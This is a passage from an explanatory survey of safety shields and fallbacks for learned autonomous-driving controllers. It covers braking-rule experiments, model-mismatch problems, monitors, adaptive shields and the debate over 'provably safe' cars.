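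The gain of 0.9 percentage points in the goal rate could easily be chance if the two sets of 2,000 runs were independent. Both controllers drove the same scenarios, so looking at the scenarios in which only one of them succeeded would be a better test than comparing totals. The safer conclusion is that the shield did not noticeably reduce the goal rate.

This result does not rule out that the shield reduces driving performance on a motorway, because the goal rate counts late and fast arrivals the same and does not measure comfort. The tested shield also did not require each plan to end in a safe state. Adding that requirement would make the car reject some actions that the tested shield allowed.

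Kochdumper and colleagues also tested a version of the shield on a physical model car about half a metre long. The network alone drove the car into an obstacle, but with the shield the car avoided it and reached its goal. The experiment shows that the method can run on a small on-board computer, but the car's top speed was 0.5 m/s, so the test provides little evidence about performance at road speeds.

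### What a cautious rule costs

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, 2025) measured how far a car travels under different braking rules. They used the same highway simulator as Prebet and colleagues, but with networks that came with the simulator's case study. One network had learned to drive fast and avoid collisions. The other was adversarial, meaning it was rewarded in training for causing collisions.

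The rules were written in Asmeta, a set of tools for describing and checking systems that move from state to state. A model checker confirmed, for example, that the rules always output a command to slow down when the gap is too small. It did not prove that slowing down prevents a collision, so these rules are closer to a carefully checked hand-built fallback than to the highway theorem.

The table shows the single-lane results with one decision per second. Each entry is an average over 50 runs, which lasted 100 simulated seconds unless the car crashed.

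| Rule | Ordinary network: distance (km) | Decisions changed | Adversarial network: distance (km) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | – | 0.08 | – |
| Brake if the gap is below a fixed worst-case distance | 0.08 | 14.7% | 1.34 | 63.0% |
| Brake if the gap is below the safe distance for the current speeds | 0.89 | 21.1% | 1.47 | 51.0% |
| As above, and accelerate if the gap is large | 1.44 | 40.3% | 1.47 | 51.0% |

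Without a rule, the adversarial network crashed in all 50 runs. There were no other crashes in these tests.

The fixed worst-case distance assumes that the ego car is travelling at top speed and the car ahead is standing still. With a top speed of 40 m/s, a reaction time of one second, and acceleration and braking of 5 m/s², that distance is

40 + 2.5 + 45²/10 = 245 metres.

The simulated car can observe vehicles only up to 200 metres away. With these numbers, it would brake whenever it saw a car ahead. If both cars are actually travelling at 20 m/s and have equally strong brakes, the distance calculated from their current speeds is only 45 metres.

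This rule reduced the ordinary network's distance by 92 per cent, from 970 to 80 metres. There were no crashes, so counting only crashes would not have revealed this loss.

Both the rule and the network contributed to this loss. Bombarda and colleagues found that the ordinary network slows to a standstill when it detects no car ahead, a situation in which the rules are inactive. The cautious rule made the car fall back until the road ahead looked empty, and the network then stopped the car. The adversarial network always commands acceleration, so it lost only 9 per cent under the same rule compared with the rule based on current speeds. The loss under a cautious rule can therefore depend more on how the learned controller reacts to an intervention than on the rule itself.

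A low intervention rate is not necessarily good. Among the three rules, the one that changed the fewest of the ordinary network's decisions led to the shortest trips, and the one that changed the most led to the longest. Some of the additional interventions were commands to speed up.

### A controller with almost no learning in it

The adversarial network always commands acceleration, so with the rule for current speeds added, the car accelerates when the gap is large enough and brakes when it is not. An engineer could write the same controller in two lines of code without any training, so this case also serves as an unintended comparison with a non-learned controller.

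This combination travelled 1.47 kilometres in 100 seconds without a crash. With the same rule, the network trained to drive well covered only 0.89 kilometres, so learning to drive well made the protected car slower in this test. Without the rule, that network covered 0.97 kilometres.

The simple strategy probably gives an uncomfortable ride. The rule changed exactly 51 of the 100 decisions in every run, and exactly 101 of 200 when the car decided twice a second. This is consistent with the car alternating between speeding up and slowing down at almost every decision. Bombarda and colleagues did not measure comfort, so their results would not show if another controller gave a smoother ride.

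Learning did better on a three-lane road. The ordinary network covered 1.97 kilometres but crashed in 4 of 50 runs. With rules for braking, accelerating and keeping right, it covered 2.01 kilometres and never crashed. However, the distance it drove in the right-hand lane fell from 1.79 to 1.34 kilometres, even though one rule was meant to keep it there. The network had learned to stay in that lane for a reward, while the rule moved the car over only when the lane was free.

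Across all tests, the cars crashed in 210 of 400 runs without rules and in 1 of 800 runs with them. Half of the runs without rules used the adversarial network, and all 200 of those ended in a crash, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary controllers.

### The price of a simple fallback

In other tests, hand-built fallbacks reduced driving performance more than the proof-based checks did on the highway. The fallback made Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot about a third slower on the square track. A non-learned controller was faster on that track than the learned one, even when the learned one ran without the fallback. Bansal and colleagues' first safety layer prevented the car from completing nine of ten trips past an obstacle in the next lane.

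These losses depend partly on how each system was designed, so they do not show that hand-built fallbacks are always slower than proved ones. The robot's fallback was slow and kept control for a long time after each takeover, and the safety layer could not tell which lane an obstacle was in. A safety proof would not have corrected either design choice. The replacement method on the highway also uses a fallback that only brakes, but it lost just 5 per cent of its reward, partly because it returned control at the next decision.

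### Computing time against caution

A check that takes too long also reduces driving performance, because the car has to follow an older plan or leave more room to react. The rules of Bombarda and colleagues added at most 6.07 seconds to a run with 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision, including the time to send each request to a separate program. The simpler formula for the highway theorem should take less time, since it only compares a few numbers.

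With the reachable sets computed in advance, Kochdumper and colleagues' shield took 43 milliseconds on average to find the nearest safe action, well under the 400 milliseconds between the car's plans. A similar calculation took 140 milliseconds on the model car's slower computer. A full-sized car at 30 m/s would travel 4.2 metres in that time.

Engineers can make the calculation faster by accepting more caution. Kochdumper and colleagues did this by combining similar safety conditions. In one of their examples, two numbers *x* and *y* between −1 and 1 describe the car's possible commands, and a safe command has to satisfy

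1.1*x* + 0.7*xy* ≤ 0.3 and 1.3*x* + 0.5*xy* ≤ 0.3.

The program replaces both conditions with a single one that must hold for every first coefficient from 1.1 to 1.3 and every second coefficient from 0.5 to 0.7. If *y* = 1, the original conditions allow *x* up to 0.167, but the combined one allows it only up to 0.15. The faster program therefore rejects a safe command with *x* = 0.16. On the CommonRoad scenarios, the faster program used 19 per cent less computing time, and the vehicle reached one fewer goal in 2,000.

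Keeping the ride comfortable can also make it harder to find a safe action. The shield can plan commands that stay constant and then jump to a new value, or commands that change smoothly. In an example by Kochdumper and colleagues, a plan with a single jump could reach more places than a smooth one, which makes it easier to find a safe way past an obstacle. But sudden changes are often less comfortable for passengers and put more strain on the machine.

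### A fairer comparison

None of the three simulation studies by Prebet, Kochdumper, Bombarda and their colleagues included a tuned non-learned controller, so they cannot show whether a protected learned controller is worth the effort. A direct test would run four cars through the same scenarios:

1. a non-learned controller, tuned for the same traffic and driving alone;
2. a learned controller with a hand-built fallback and a switching rule based on engineering judgement;
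3. the same learned controller with masking or projection based on a proved model;
4. the same learned controller alone, to show what each form of protection changes.

All four would need the same sensors, brakes and reaction time. Otherwise, a difference in performance might come from better information. In the code checks by Nenchev and colleagues, for example, only the predictive controller knew the lead car's acceleration.

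The researchers should report crashes separately from travel time, comfort and following distance, and results in ordinary traffic separately from those in emergencies. They would need about 7,800 independent runs per controller to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a difference as small as the one in the CommonRoad results (95.35 against 96.25 per cent of goals reached). Running every controller on the same scenarios and comparing the results pair by pair could reduce that number.

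## What happens when the road does something the model leaves out?

A safety proof holds only while the car and the traffic behave as the model assumes. In their 2025 highway study, Prebet and colleagues found that even a simulator differed from their model in three ways.

In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" command described earlier only lowers a target speed, so the car can keep accelerating. The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the model's range. In some runs, the car crashed despite making an emergency stop from a state where, according to the theorem, braking prevents a crash.

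The simulator's time steps caused these last crashes. If a simulator keeps each car's speed constant within a step, a braking car travels slightly too far. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s, and both brake at 5 m/s². The ego car should gain 80 metres on the lead car before both have stopped. In a simulation with ten steps a second it gains 81 metres, and with a hundred it gains 80.1. If the gap between them is 80.5 metres when they start braking, the cars collide only in the coarser simulation. Prebet and colleagues saw such crashes disappear with finer steps, although in almost all of these cases the network's own driving still ended in a crash.

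Engineers who find a mismatch between the model and the simulator have to decide which to correct. Prebet and colleagues kept the model because it followed a written specification, but they point out that one may not always exist. The choice matters because a real car's speed controller might work like the simulator's default setting, in which case the proof would not cover that car.

### A fallback can fail for the same reason

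A hand-built fallback does not protect against a wrong model if the fallback relies on that model too. In the highway study, the fallback and the mask use the same formula, so both would have accepted a "brake" command that speeds the car up, and the fallback would have issued it in response to danger.

The Simplex architecture has this weakness whenever its decision module predicts the car's motion with the wrong equations. For example, Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot stayed within its limit in simulation but exceeded it in physical tests. A fallback can help against a wrong model only if it uses something independent of that model, such as a separate sensor or an extra margin found in road tests.

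### A safety net that did not fit the vehicle

*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* describes a case in which the gap between the model and reality kept a finished proof from protecting a real vehicle. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, from HRL Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University, worked with a US Army research centre on an autonomous Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its pure-pursuit controller usually drove slowly and did not always follow complicated paths accurately, and users said it felt "somewhat robotic". The researchers wanted to replace it with a neural network that drove faster and more precisely, with a safety net derived from a proof.

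A separate planner gives the vehicle a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading, a maximum speed and an error margin. The proof must establish which waypoints the vehicle can reach from its current state, because no controller can follow a path that bends more sharply than the vehicle can turn.

Kopylov and colleagues described the vehicle by two points, *l* and *r*, which lie one minimum turning radius to its left and right. These are the centres of the tightest circles it can drive. The waypoint has two matching points, *A* and *B*, and the vehicle has arrived when

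|*l* − *A*| < 2*ε* and |*r* − *B*| < 2*ε*.

This combines errors in position and heading. With a turning radius of 5 metres and *ε* at 0.17 metres, a vehicle with exactly the right heading can be up to 34 centimetres from the waypoint, and one exactly on the waypoint can be up to about 3.9 degrees off its heading. The two points also made the proof manageable, because with ordinary coordinates the formulas were so large that a computer algebra program spent hours trying to simplify them.

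The researchers proved in KeYmaera X that a vehicle in the safe region stays there if it takes a safe action, and that every safe state has a safe action unless the vehicle has already reached the waypoint. Together, these theorems mean that the vehicle can stay in the safe region until it arrives.

The theorems assume that the vehicle is a point on flat ground, that its steering responds instantly, and that the controller can act at any moment. The second theorem guarantees that the safe action stays safe for some time, but that time may be too short for a computer that makes decisions at fixed intervals.

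The network's reward came from the same geometry. At each step it received

−√(|*l* − *A*|² + |*r* − *B*|²) − *λ* max(0, *v* − *v*_max),

which penalises distance from the waypoint and excess speed, with *λ* setting the weight of the speed penalty. The first training simulation used a bicycle model, which represents the vehicle by one front and one rear wheel. Like the proof, it had instant steering, though it also included a model of the tyres. The network reached more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the safety net worked as intended.

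The network did not transfer to the real MRZR, whose controls were slower and less accurate than the simulated ones. If the steering took 0.3 seconds to respond at 5 m/s, the vehicle would travel 1.5 metres before it started to turn, more than four times the 34-centimetre tolerance. The planner, which nobody had verified, also produced waypoints that were infeasible under the proof, partly because the proof's first definition of feasibility was too cautious. Kopylov and colleagues relaxed the definition, redid the proof and retrained the network.

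They then switched to a more detailed simulation developed by Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center and calibrated it to the MRZR. A network trained in this simulation performed well on the real vehicle. The army team reported that it stayed closer to the planned path than pure pursuit, drove more smoothly around obstacles and was reliably faster. They also compared it to a student driver, saying that it sometimes accelerated too hard and did not feel fully in control at high speed. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that learning improved the driving.

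The safety net, however, matched the bicycle simulation rather than the real MRZR. The network that worked on the MRZR was trained in a simulation that the proof did not cover. Kopylov and colleagues state that the safety net is "not yet applicable to the real vehicle".

Proving a more realistic model safe would be difficult. The existing proof took several person-months and was, as far as the researchers knew, the largest safety proof done in KeYmaera X. They thought the same manual approach was unlikely to work for a model with several wheels, friction, delays and uneven ground.

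### Checking whether the model still fits

A car can use a ModelPlex model monitor to check whether its model is wrong. Under Justified Speculative Control, Fulton and Platzer's method, the learned controller may choose any action after the monitor finds a mismatch. When the model is wrong, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, and limiting the car to the actions proved safe could rule out one that would help.

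Fulton and Platzer tested their controller on simulated cruise control with an error that the model left out, which moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent. After 100,000 training steps, their controller crashed from 5 of 12,848 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary reinforcement learning. But from 12,359 of the starting states, it braked so much that it lost the car ahead.

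In a second version, the controller earned reward for returning to states that fit the model. This made little difference when errors were rare: there were two crashes instead of three. When the error probability was 50 per cent, crashes fell from 41 to 34. Neither version is guaranteed to be safe in these tests, because the safety theorem applies only when the model is accurate.

A monitor may also detect the problem too late. In the earlier highway example, two cars travel at 30 m/s and the ego car holds its speed at a gap of 70 metres. The proof assumes that the ego car's brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², but on a wet road they deliver only 4 m/s². The lead car now brakes at 8 m/s². The ego car brakes one second later, and only then can the monitor detect the weak braking. The ego car needs 112.5 metres to stop, but the lead car's final position is only 91.25 metres ahead, so it hits the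 lead car at about 13 m/s (47 km/h).

Some mismatches between the model and the road never show up in the monitor's data. For example, if the model includes only two cars, a lorry approaching from behind won't appear in that data, so the monitor can't flag it.

In early experiments, Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator differed from their model so often that a strict monitor would have switched off the mask in most states. They therefore checked only whether the car was still in the invariant. This keeps the mask on, but the monitor detects weak brakes only after the car has come too close. Justified Speculative Control then lets the network choose any action, including accelerating. On a road where braking usually helps, a fallback that brakes after a mismatch seems better, even though no proof supports it in that situation.

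### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The car may take only actions that are safe in all of them. After each action, the program discards every model that the observed motion contradicts.

Suppose the brakes deliver 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the commanded rate, and the strongest command is 5 m/s². At first the required gap has to be based on the weakest case, 3 m/s², so the car needs 128.75 metres to hold its speed at 30 m/s. It then brakes with a command of 1 m/s² and slows at 0.8 m/s². Only the 80 per cent model fits this result, so the required gap falls to 91.25 metres.

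A version of the method favours such informative actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that it eventually eliminates every wrong model, with probability 1, if the car always has an action that is safe in all the models and whose outcome would rule out a wrong one. That condition can fail on a real road. Gentle braking won't reveal a slippery surface, because the car slows normally until the tyres lose their grip.

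In a cruise control simulation, the car's acceleration was multiplied by an unknown factor that could change between runs. Over 1,000 training runs, the method earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control and had no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models is accurate. If the brakes in the example deliver 70 per cent, the first gentle braking eliminates all three models. The published algorithm then permits every action, because it has no model left to check actions against. Engineers who use it would have to add a fallback for that case.

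### Shields with adjustable limits

A list of candidates can miss a value that lies between two of them. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, instead prove a controller safe for a whole range of values, and the shield narrows the range while the system runs. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command *u* accelerates at *θu* + *φ*, where *θ* and *φ* are unknown. If *B* is the strongest braking command, the train can rely on braking of at least

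*θ*_min *B* − *φ*_max.

Suppose *B* is 5 m/s², *θ* is at least 0.7 and *φ* is at most 0.5 m/s². The guaranteed braking is 3 m/s², and a train at 30 m/s needs 150 metres to stop. If measurements show that *θ* is at least 0.9 and *φ* is at most 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 102 metres.

Measurement noise can make a new limit wrong. Engineers set a maximum total probability of failure, and each new limit uses up part of it. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* independent measurements needs a safety margin of *zσ*/√*n*. For an error probability of 10⁻⁸, *z* is about 5.6, so if *σ* is 0.5 m/s², the margin is 2.8 m/s² for one measurement and 0.56 m/s² for the average of 25. The program must choose which measurements to average without looking at their values, since it could otherwise pick the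 most favourable ones. Once the allowed probability of failure is used up, the shield keeps its last limits.

The table shows the average reward after training. The crash counts are averages for the unshielded controllers during training. No shielded controller crashed.

| Task | No shield | Crashes without shield | Fixed shield | Adjustable shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over a hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
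| Train on unfamiliar, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

In the train and aircraft tasks, the adjustable shield recovered about half to nearly all of the reward lost with the fixed shield. The robot could not learn to find the bridge with a fixed shield, but with an adjustable one it learned to switch on its lamp near the river and search along the bank. Feng and colleagues did not test road cars.

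Their theorem limits the probability of an unsafe state to the chosen budget, but only in a *compatible* environment, where the equations have the right form and the noise follows the assumed distribution. A vehicle that responds late, like the MRZR, does not fit an equation that only scales and shifts the command, however many measurements the shield takes. The risk also adds up, so a budget of 10⁻⁷ per trip allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 per cent over 10,000 trips.

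### Widening the model to cover measurements

Engineers can also use recorded data to widen the model before the car drives. Fulton and Platzer wrote programs that change a model's equations, its controller and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the motion and enlarges the controller's safety margins to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that can move in a circle. A third learns simple equations of motion from recorded data and produces a controller with a safety proof.

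A wider model for the MRZR could allow any path within a measured distance of the ideal one, without describing every wheel. The proof would then cover slow steering and uneven ground as long as the errors stayed within that distance, but fewer waypoints would count as feasible.

Recorded data cannot establish a worst case. Suppose engineers test a car's brakes 100 times and use the weakest result as the guaranteed braking rate. If the next hard stop happens under the same range of conditions, there is a 1 in 101 chance that the brakes will do worse. Assuming a braking rate below the weakest result reduces this risk but increases the following distance. Tests on dry roads, however many there are, don't show how the car brakes on ice.

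### When the sensors are wrong

Perception errors are a separate problem, because all of these remedies depend on correct measurements. If a camera misses a stationary car, the data show an empty road, which is consistent with the model, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the camera then detects the car 30 metres ahead, the monitor can register the sudden change, but an ego car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop.

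Averaging reduces independent random errors but does not correct a constant one. If a radar overestimates every distance by 2 metres, the average of a hundred readings is still 2 metres too long.

A car may also detect an object without knowing what it is. Fulton and Platzer's candidate models can cover this, for example by allowing an obstacle to stand still, move in a straight line or weave from side to side. In one of their simulations, a car crosses a junction and then approaches a pedestrian who may stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. The program restores the full list of candidates when the car starts the next part of the trip, so what it learned about one road user does not carry over to another.

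This works for movements that engineers thought of in advance. A toddler, a dog or someone on a new kind of scooter may move in a way that isn't on the list. Tests can measure how often a perception system makes mistakes in familiar scenes, but the results are a poor guide to how it will handle objects unlike any in the training data. Some safety researchers conclude that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world. They want manufacturers to keep looking for near misses after a car goes on sale, find their causes and change the design.

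### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, has become a test case for this question. The rules cover following distance, lane changes, right of way and caution where visibility is poor. Some advocates of provably safe AI argue that a car obeying them will not cause an accident if its sensors work and other road users follow the rules. A small program, proved correct, could then block any rule-breaking command from a learned controller.

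Critics object that the rules do not capture safe driving, and that the hard part is getting from the simplified world of the proof to a real street. On a slippery road, the car may misjudge its braking distance even if every sensor works. Its software may misread the layout of a junction, or an obstruction may force it to leave the road for a few metres. A car could obey the rules and still drive recklessly near pedestrians if the rules assume people behave more predictably than they do.

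Advocates first claimed that such cars would *have* accidents only if their sensors failed. After critics pointed out that the proof does not establish this, the advocates changed "have" to "cause", which makes the claim much narrower.

Advocates also reply that the rules cover pedestrians. On a residential street, a car must give way to pedestrians and stay at least 50 centimetres away from them, even if it accelerates throughout its reaction time before braking. Suppose the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and it brakes at 5 m/s². To stop in time for a child who steps out 8 metres ahead and stands still, the car can be travelling at no more than about 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h. Whether it must drive this slowly past every parked van depends on what the rules assume about hidden pedestrians. Advocates accept that a car may hit someone who suddenly runs into its path,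 and say that a careful human driver might too. They leave slippery roads and worn brakes to conventional safety engineering, which already estimates how often components fail.

Critics also expect the blocking program either to restrict the car so much that it drives badly or to allow actions that nobody has proved safe. Advocates answer that the program mostly has to limit speed and check lane changes with simple formulas. The highway experiments support the advocates for a single lane, where masking caused no measurable loss of reward in ordinary traffic. The experiments did not include pedestrians, junctions or roadworks, the situations that worry critics.

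People on both sides have accepted a more modest name, "provable safety modulo assumptions". Engineers would publish the assumptions with the proof and measure progress by how many they can weaken or remove. For the highway theorem, the assumptions would include the lead car's maximum braking and the ego car's reaction time, sensor accuracy and minimum braking.
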